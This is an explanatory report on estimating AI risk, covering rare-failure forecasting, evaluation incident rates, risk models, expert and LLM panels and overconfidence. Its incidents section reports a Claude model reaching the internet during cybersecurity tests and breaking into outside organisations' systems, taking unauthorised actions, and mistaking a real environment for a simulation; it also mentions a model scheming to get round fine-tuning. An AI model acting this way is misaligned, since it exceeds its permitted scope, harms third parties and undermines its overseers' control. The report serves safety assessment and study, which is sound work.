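Some researchers therefore try to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues use the fact that a model's answers to the same query vary. A query that the model refuses in a short test may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, and they forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of queries.

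The forecast converts each elicitation probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect the highest scores to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries n:

−ln(−ln q) = A + B ln n.

This means −ln q shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a q of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a q of one in 10,000. Then −ln q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases in queries bring it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the worst query in 100,000 should get a harmful answer 1.7% of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, which makes the forecast sensitive to luck in the choice of queries.

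They tested the method on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using 100,000 queries written by another model. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

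The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the forecasts that missed by more than tenfold were off by a geometric average of at least 3,000-fold. The probabilities were usually tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. But tiny probabilities matter when attackers can keep trying. If 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

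Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's probabilities for each word. A smaller and more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key ingredient or similar keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

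Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because they had to check the forecasts against real queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion deployed ones would require extrapolating by six. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, so the accuracy figures don't apply when attackers adapt.

### Outputs too rare to sample

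Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used much smaller models, with one, two and four layers, for which they could measure the true probabilities. They defined eight artificial sources of text and asked how often a random input would make the model choose a particular token next. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs from each source through each model and found tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each of four estimators a budget of only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

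Two of the estimators use importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution in which the rare output is common, and counts each occurrence with a weight:

weight = chance of the input in the original distribution / chance in the new one.

Suppose a model fails exactly when a prompt contains a certain trigger word, which appears in one prompt in a million. If the tester puts the word in half of the test prompts, each failure gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. Half of the trials fail, so the weighted average is one in a million, the correct rate, and a few hundred trials are enough for a good estimate. However, the estimate leaves out failures from any other trigger that the tester's search doesn't find.

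The other two estimators extrapolate from the model's internal activity, so they don't need to find an input that causes the failure. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded state of the model into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recorded states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

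Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, and the simpler extrapolation method barely beat guessing a constant. But many of the raw estimates were zero, which the scoring rule can't handle, so Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates using outputs whose true probabilities they already knew.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those true probabilities in a real assessment. They retested the methods on small models, with a scoring rule that accepts estimates of zero. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced the output, so it returned zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treats the two parts as independent when they are not.

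Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages, much as six steps of one in ten give a probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better. A safety assessor would normally prefer to overestimate the risk, so Quadratic Logit Decomposition may be the better choice despite being less accurate.

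Newer work applies similar ideas to full-sized models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, samples answers from that version, and reweights them to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer to a particular query. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use the staged approach to estimate how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 runs per estimate.

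Eshra and colleagues generate prompts by a mathematical recipe based on another model's vocabulary, so that they know the probability of every prompt. Because their estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model, they warn against reading the figures as rates in deployment. A method like theirs can solve the problem of rarity without establishing how the artificial prompts relate to what users type.

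### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

An incident rate depends on what is counted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and broke into the systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs, which gives a rate of 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.2). The incidents involved six runs, and counting those instead would give a rate of 4.3 per 100,000. But four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same company, so they aren't four independent events.

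Anthropic describes the denominator as evaluation runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access", a weaker condition than having an open connection. Mowshowitz goes beyond this wording by writing as if the AI had open access in all 141,006 runs. If only 1,000 of the runs had a working connection, for example, the rate among those would be 3 in 1,000, or 141 times higher. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in September that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the figure covers.

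The count was also incomplete. Anthropic reported in a later assessment that its search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further incidents as severe.

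| What someone counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three incidents | 141,006 runs that could have obtained internet access | 2.1 per 100,000 |
| Four incidents | about 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 0.8 per 100 million |
| Runs with a severely harmful action by Mythos 5 | 150 simulated runs designed to provoke one | 82% |

From the first row to the second, the number of incidents rises by one and the rate falls by a factor of about 2,500. The two 95% intervals are far apart because each reflects only chance variation in the number of incidents.

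None of these figures is a deployment rate. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, because in every incident the prompt told Claude to break into a system and stated that it had no internet access. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards it puts on released models, and it later found that one released model's cyber classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and actions) would have stopped the three original incidents. But many deployed agents have internet access by design, so they don't need a misconfiguration to reach a real target. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, not counted in the table, in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

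It helps to split the deployment rate into two factors:

rate of harm = chance that the conditions for it arise × chance of harm when they do.

Anthropic used simulations to try to estimate the second factor. In a scenario modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks these rates are probably too high, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning also correctly treated the simulated situation as in some way fake.

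In the real incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning, although it was real. Anthropic reran parts of that transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, and the model mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. The simulated runs may therefore predict real behaviour better than their artificial setting suggests, at least for this model.

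Anthropic had seen no warning of behaviour this severe in its tests before release. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of realism and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in deployment, and it could not find out by running more simulations.

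## Probabilities from risk models and expert judgement

If a harm has never happened, there is no record from which to calculate its rate. A developer who needs its probability can break the path to the harm into stages. Some stages will have happened before even if the whole sequence hasn't, and experts can estimate the probabilities of the rest.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews the risk modeling methods that other industries use. Analysts can work backwards from a harm to the combinations of failures that would cause it (a fault tree), or forwards from an initial event, such as the release of a model (an event tree). A Bayesian network shows how the probability of each stage depends on the others. A copula describes how strongly several uncertain quantities move together, without specifying a cause. All of these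 methods take a capability score as an input and produce a likelihood and an amount of harm.

Touzet and colleagues think risk models should supply evidence for safety cases, and that a safety case can't replace a risk model. People writing a safety case look for the smallest set of evidence that supports a claim, whereas risk modellers try to map every way the harm could come about. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who held a workshop with 22 experts, also see risk models as evidence for safety cases. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, they warn that a model covering only some of the possible scenarios may give a lower bound on the total risk. That is enough for comparing safeguards, but a safety case needs an upper bound.

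### A small ransomware model

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack five companies a year. (All the figures in this example are invented.) An attack succeeds if the group breaks in, spreads through the network and encrypts the files. Each of these stages works 30% of the time, and each successful attack costs $2 million. If the stages are independent, 0.3³ = 2.7% of the 500 attacks succeed, and the expected loss is $27 million a year.

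But a company that is careless about one defence is probably careless about others. Suppose each stage works 50% of the time against half of the companies and 10% of the time against the other half. The average for each stage is still 30%, but the chance that an attack succeeds is now

½ × 0.5³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 6.3%,

and the expected loss is $63 million. Assuming independence hid more than half of the risk.

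Analysts can avoid this error by estimating the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones succeeded. Most groups that break in do so at a careless company, so the second stage succeeds 43.3% of the time after the first, and the third succeeds 48.5% of the time after both. Multiplying 30%, 43.3% and 48.5% gives the correct 6.3%.

So far the risk model has treated the 30% as known, but the analyst may be unsure how much an AI model helps attackers. Treating all companies alike again, the analyst can replace the 30% with a Beta distribution with a = 3 and b = 7, which has a mean of 30% and a 5% chance of exceeding 55%. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for each stage, calculates the expected loss, and repeats this thousands of times.

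If the simulation draws the three values separately, a high value for one stage usually comes with lower values for the others. The average loss is still $27 million, and 5% of the runs exceed about $74 million. If the AI model's skill determines all three stages, the simulation should use the same draw for each. The average then rises to $45 million, and 5% of the runs exceed about $166 million.

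According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models of AI risk assume that their quantities are independent of each other. They think this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. However, 5 quantities form 10 pairs that might be related, and 10 quantities form 45. Estimating all those relationships could add more uncertainty than it removes, so they see a strong case for models with few parts.

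### From benchmark results to risk figures

The analyst still needs to know how a benchmark score changes the chance of success at each stage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a direct formula from capability to risk as desirable, but instead uses expert estimates of each quantity at several levels of capability.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for a single stage. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group without AI help has a 25% chance of developing and deploying malware inside a large company. They then described five exercises from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and asked for each one how likely the group would be to succeed if that exercise were the hardest its AI model could solve. They invited 20 experts, and seven answered all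 the questions. Two of the seven had misunderstood what they were estimating, so the analysis used the answers of the other five.

For the easiest exercise, the final estimates of those five experts ranged from 25.5% to 28%. For the second hardest, three gave 55% to 60% and two gave 33%, so the average of 48% is far from every individual estimate.

The three high estimates came from one discussion group and the two low ones from the other. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them greatly. The second thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that isolated exercises leave out. The groups therefore disagreed about whether the test represents real attacks, and more exercises of the same kind would not resolve that. The researchers recommend "uplift studies", which measure how much better people do at a realistic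 task with AI help.

Some of the same researchers later built nine full models, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The models cover scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. The starting values come from past attacks in which AI gave little or no help.

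Experts estimated the chance that each step would succeed given that the previous one had. This is enough only if success at one step means that all the earlier ones succeeded too. In the invented example, an expert who considered only the second step when estimating the third would give 43.3% instead of 48.5%, and the overall chance would be 5.6%.

The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They worked on one model, of a ransomware attack on a small company, which could require 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, even though AI help was supposed to raise it.

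Some experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as might be expected, but others hardly did. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact results for decisions, and published them partly so that others could say which numbers they dispute.

### Delphi panels and performance weighting

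Both studies used versions of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts first answer alone and write down their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, sometimes over several rounds. In the IDEA version used here, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. They then discuss their reasons, mainly to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and answer again. They don't have to agree, because the organisers combine the second answers mathematically.

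The organisers can weight all experts equally or give more weight to better judges. In a method developed by Roger Cooke, experts also give ranges for quantities whose true values the organisers already know. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true value about as often as the experts' stated confidence implies. Narrowness matters because very wide ranges are nearly always right but uninformative. For AI risk, the organisers could use past incidents or benchmark results as test questions, but doing well on those may not show that someone can judge an unprecedented catastrophe.

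*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. One assessment of five American nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. AI models can change substantially in that time, so researchers have started experimenting with simulated experts.

### Panels of language models

Barrett and colleagues built a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and divided 40 roles among them, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, received a summary of the panel's answers and estimated again. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds, although those answers may not be more accurate.

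Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All were posted after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, but it also tended to give less extreme probabilities. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For example, one who gives every event a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated if 40% of them happen. The panel's better calibration therefore doesn't establish that it was better at telling which events were likely.

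Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to estimate the probabilities of eight defeaters in the cyber safety case. Seven got probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the defeater that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. The eighth, that a model might scheme to get round fine-tuning, got 19%. Ten repeats gave similar estimates, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but repeating it would not reveal an error shared by all 50 copies.

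Lorenz and Fritz ran stricter tests with panels of five LLM experts. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and had the panel estimate it from other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the experts, the average error on three benchmarks was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. The estimates became much less accurate when the researchers also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels had been using relevant information. However, across all the models tested, the experts' stated ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

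They also repeated the ransomware study. After discussion, estimates from simulated experts with different roles but the same underlying model differed by an average of 0.5 points, while estimates for the same role on different models differed by 4.4. This suggests that Barrett and colleagues' panel of assigned roles was much less diverse than a panel of 50 people would have been.

Simulated panels are easy to question again. When the panels' estimates of ransom payments came out too low, Lorenz and Fritz read the panels' reasoning. Four of the five experts in each panel had started by multiplying the average payment of $550,000 by the 30% of victims who pay, although the question concerned only those who pay. With a clearer question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median.

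In the original ransomware study, Murray and colleagues compared their nine experts with a simulated panel. The panel's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% lower, the total risk would be 97% lower. In the full model, the increase in risk calculated from the human experts' answers could be more than ten times as large as the increase calculated from the simulated panel's.

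Jackson and colleagues add that using language models to assess the risks of language models is circular. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and give biased answers.

### Which average to report

Skewed estimates make a large difference to the headline figure. For quantities without a natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, whose mean is

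(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6.

If the number of attackers is most likely 20 but could be anywhere from 10 to 400, the mean is about 82. Multiplying the most likely values together would seriously underestimate the expected loss. The human experts' distribution for total risk was so skewed that the mean was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes.

In two of the nine scenarios, modelled risk fell when attackers got the best AI available at the time. Murray and colleagues say this happened because the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead some attackers and gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the starting estimates. In the example above, cutting the highest value from 400 to 60 lowers the mean from 82 to 25 without changing the most likely value. A drop in estimated risk may therefore come from experts neglecting extreme outcomes.

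Combining experts' answers raises the same problem. Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The geometric mean of the odds, in the last row of the table, is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, converted back to a probability.

| Average | The five estimates | If the highest is 60% | If the lowest is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
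| Simple mean | 7.2% | 13.2% | 7.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.74% | 0.95% | 0.30% |

The simple mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, while the geometric mean is sensitive to both very high and very low estimates. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is the simple mean. Murray and colleagues' simulation works this way, choosing one expert at random for each run and using all of that expert's answers. The geometric mean is easier to defend if the experts are all estimating the same number and tend to be too high or too low by some factor.

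Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates considers means misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. In the online discussion of the paper, Bates accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means. Someone weighing expected harm needs a mean, because much of that harm comes from the possibility that the risk is high. A developer can avoid the dispute by publishing the individual estimates.

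### Are catastrophe probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Averaging estimates does not make them reliable if they have no sound basis. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction lack such a basis.

Their first premise is that a government must justify restricting what people do. If it relies on a probability, the forecaster must give reasons that a sceptic could accept. They don't object to companies using such forecasts privately, but a regulator who relied on a company's figure would need to justify it. Bayesians can agree and point out that a government that does nothing also relies on a judgement about the risk.

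Narayanan and Kapoor then consider three possible grounds for a probability. The first is past experience. Car insurers can use the records of similar drivers, but forecasters of AI extinction have had to use reference classes such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, which are weak evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. The second is theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI development.

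Bayesians reply that similarity is a matter of degree, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept, and that a staged model can use data for whichever stages have them. This is a good answer for ransomware, where most of the stages have happened many times, but a much weaker one for extinction, because there are no data on the most important stages.

The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite as evidence a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. For "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, the median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Their written reasons contained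 a lot of speculation and no quantitative models.

The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismisses the essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning. For a Bayesian, a probability can be meaningful without a reference class. This argument defends holding a probability but doesn't explain why anyone else should accept it.

Some decisions don't require a precise figure. At least three-quarters of the AI experts and more than half of the superforecasters would support a policy that is worthwhile if the risk exceeds 0.1%. Most of both groups would not support one that requires a risk above 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the forecasters may all share the same biases, in which case their agreement proves little.

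A forecaster might instead defend an estimate by pointing to a good track record. Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill on ordinary questions doesn't show skill on very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who is always right and another who is equally good except that they never give a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, covering events from very unlikely to very likely, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy.

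That number is so large because luck on the ordinary questions hides the difference. Checking the rare events separately is much easier. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. As with 300 clean trials, that result would be unlikely if 1% were right. So we can detect large overestimates if there are enough similar rare events. For AI extinction there are no similar events to check, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection.

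Their last premise is that the estimates are probably too high. They argue that people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, which is reasonable. They also argue that unsure forecasters should report the high end of their range because another common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens. This second argument is mistaken, because forecasters get the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the mean of their beliefs. Someone who thinks 1% and one in a million equally plausible should report about 0.5%, since the lower figure adds almost nothing to the mean, and reporting 0.5% doesn't exaggerate what they believe.

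Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Governments can do this without estimating a probability, but it rules out withholding a useful model, which does more good than harm only if the model is dangerous enough. Whoever decides whether to release the model still has to judge how large the risk is.

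## Overconfidence in reported results

People who estimate risks usually understate how wrong they could be. Most of the evidence for this comes from fields where people could later check estimates against better measurements or actual accidents. The record for AI is shorter, and its errors go in both directions. Some uncertainty ranges are too narrow for statistical reasons, such as treating repeated attempts as independent, but many of the worst errors come from something nobody thought to include.

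### Error bars in physics and medicine

Physicists have measured constants such as the speed of light many times with growing precision, so earlier error bars can be checked against later values. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. If the uncertainties had been accurate, about 2% of new results would have fallen more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old ones. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) put the actual share at about 10% to 40%.

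Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, made a similar check on 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Two measurements of the same quantity should differ by more than twice their combined standard uncertainty about 5% of the time. The actual rate was 16% in particle and nuclear physics, 18% in medicine, and 35% when many laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer. Covering 95% of the differences would require a range nearly twice as wide in medicine and more than four times as wide for the laboratory comparisons.

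The cause of such an error can be very hard to guess. In one large particle collider's first five years of operation, nobody suspected that current leaking from local railway lines was affecting measurements of a particle's mass. Recording more collisions would not have removed that error.

Expert judgement is also overconfident. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when people, including experts, give ranges they are 98% sure contain the true value, the value typically falls outside the range 20% to 45% of the time. Weather forecasters are much better calibrated because they predict many similar events and soon learn what happened.

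### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 explosion of the shuttle Challenger. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one, but it eventually lost two in 135 flights.

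The managers had evidence that should have worried them. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed. Hot gas had also eroded the rubber seals on some shuttle flights. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because a seal in an experiment had failed only when cut three times as deep as the erosion. Feynman objected that engineers had not designed the seals to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

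Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of flight experience to work out the shuttle's risk at each stage of the program. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The 24 successful flights before Challenger had made managers more confident without making the shuttle much safer.

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) estimate that the risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have shown. They estimate that this ratio was about three for the early Atlas rockets, about ten for the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about one for the Delta rocket, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket. These ratios are rough, but they suggest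 that unknown risks matter most when a design is new.

Benjamin and colleagues also compare a well-known prediction for nuclear reactors, one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with the three melts that occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years. The observed rate is four times the prediction. Three accidents are too few to estimate that ratio precisely, but if the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would have been only about 4%.

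### Misjudging AI

In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The result is weak evidence about today's much stronger tools, but it shows that people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work even after doing it.

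Forecasters have tended to make the opposite mistake of expecting too little progress. In the 2022 tournament on extinction risk, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, but there have been others. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged forecasts for several AI benchmarks. Forecasters expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be about 13% by mid-2022, but it was 50%. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

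A developer that expects too little progress may have its safeguards ready too late, while one that overrates a model may spend money on safeguards it doesn't need yet.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development as "very low". The concern is that AI able to do AI research could accelerate progress dangerously. Anthropic could no longer easily use its tests to rule out that the model had this ability. On one internal set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit the designer had set for ruling out that a model is equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

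Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better tools and supporting software. The threshold was a probability above 50%, and Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) identifies several problems with the survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. METR recommends a larger sample, but even if 1,600 people chose that answer, the probability could still be anywhere from 0% to 50%. METR also suggests adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

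Five of the 16 respondents had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without any pressure, following up only the worrying answers is a problem because nobody would have found out if some of the other 11 had also misread the question.

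One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted them among those who thought the model fell short. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. METR called the inaccuracy a significant issue in its original review, then removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

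METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered these issues minor. It was more concerned about whether staff could judge what a fairly unfamiliar model might do with better tools, and cited its experience with developers. The developers in its trial had overestimated AI, so the same bias would make the staff's answers too high. But nobody knows whether it applies to a different question about a different model.

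Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI doesn't have to replace researchers completely to be dangerous. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the overall direction, which could still accelerate progress enormously.

METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports since release that the model had automated research in a key field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. The months of public use came after Anthropic gave its rating in February, so they could not justify that rating.

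### Allowing for a flawed argument

In the earlier example of a claimed risk of one in ten million, nearly all the risk came from the possibility that the argument was wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula:

overall risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

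Suppose the calculated risk is one in a million, the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The overall risk is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101,

or about one in 10,000. That is 100 times the calculated figure. Further work to reduce the calculated risk to one in a billion would hardly change the total.

Both of the 1% figures can be criticized as guesses, but Ord and colleagues give some evidence about the chance of a flaw. By one estimate, 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives are at stake. A safety argument for an American particle collider had around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of error.

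That collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in the case for its safety. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The researchers corrected the argument and still found a negligible risk. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and the risk given a flaw is harder to estimate than the probability of a flaw. The table shows how much these two guesses matter when the calculated risk is one in a million.

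| Chance that the argument is flawed | Overall risk if a flaw means a 1 in 10,000 risk | Overall risk if a flaw means a 1 in 100 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 92,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The overall risk varies by a factor of about 900, so a developer couldn't report the corrected figure with any confidence. The correction is more useful for working backwards from a target risk. A developer who wants to claim an overall risk of 1 in 100,000, and accepts a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, has to argue that the risk would be below about 1 in 1,100 even if it were.

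Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, answers the complaint about guesswork by saying that risk managers often have no alternative to imprecise and disputed expert probabilities. Leaving out the correction for a possible flaw in an argument means setting the chance of a flaw at zero, which is a worse guess than 1%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a probability that low.

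Ord and colleagues argue that correcting for possible flaws in an argument doesn't rule out every action. We have no more reason to think that dropping a pencil will destroy the world than that not dropping it will, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reasoning doesn't help a developer whose model has known ways of causing harm, but the developer could look for a second argument that the risk is low. If two independent arguments each support a risk of one in a million and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk in the example then falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500,000.

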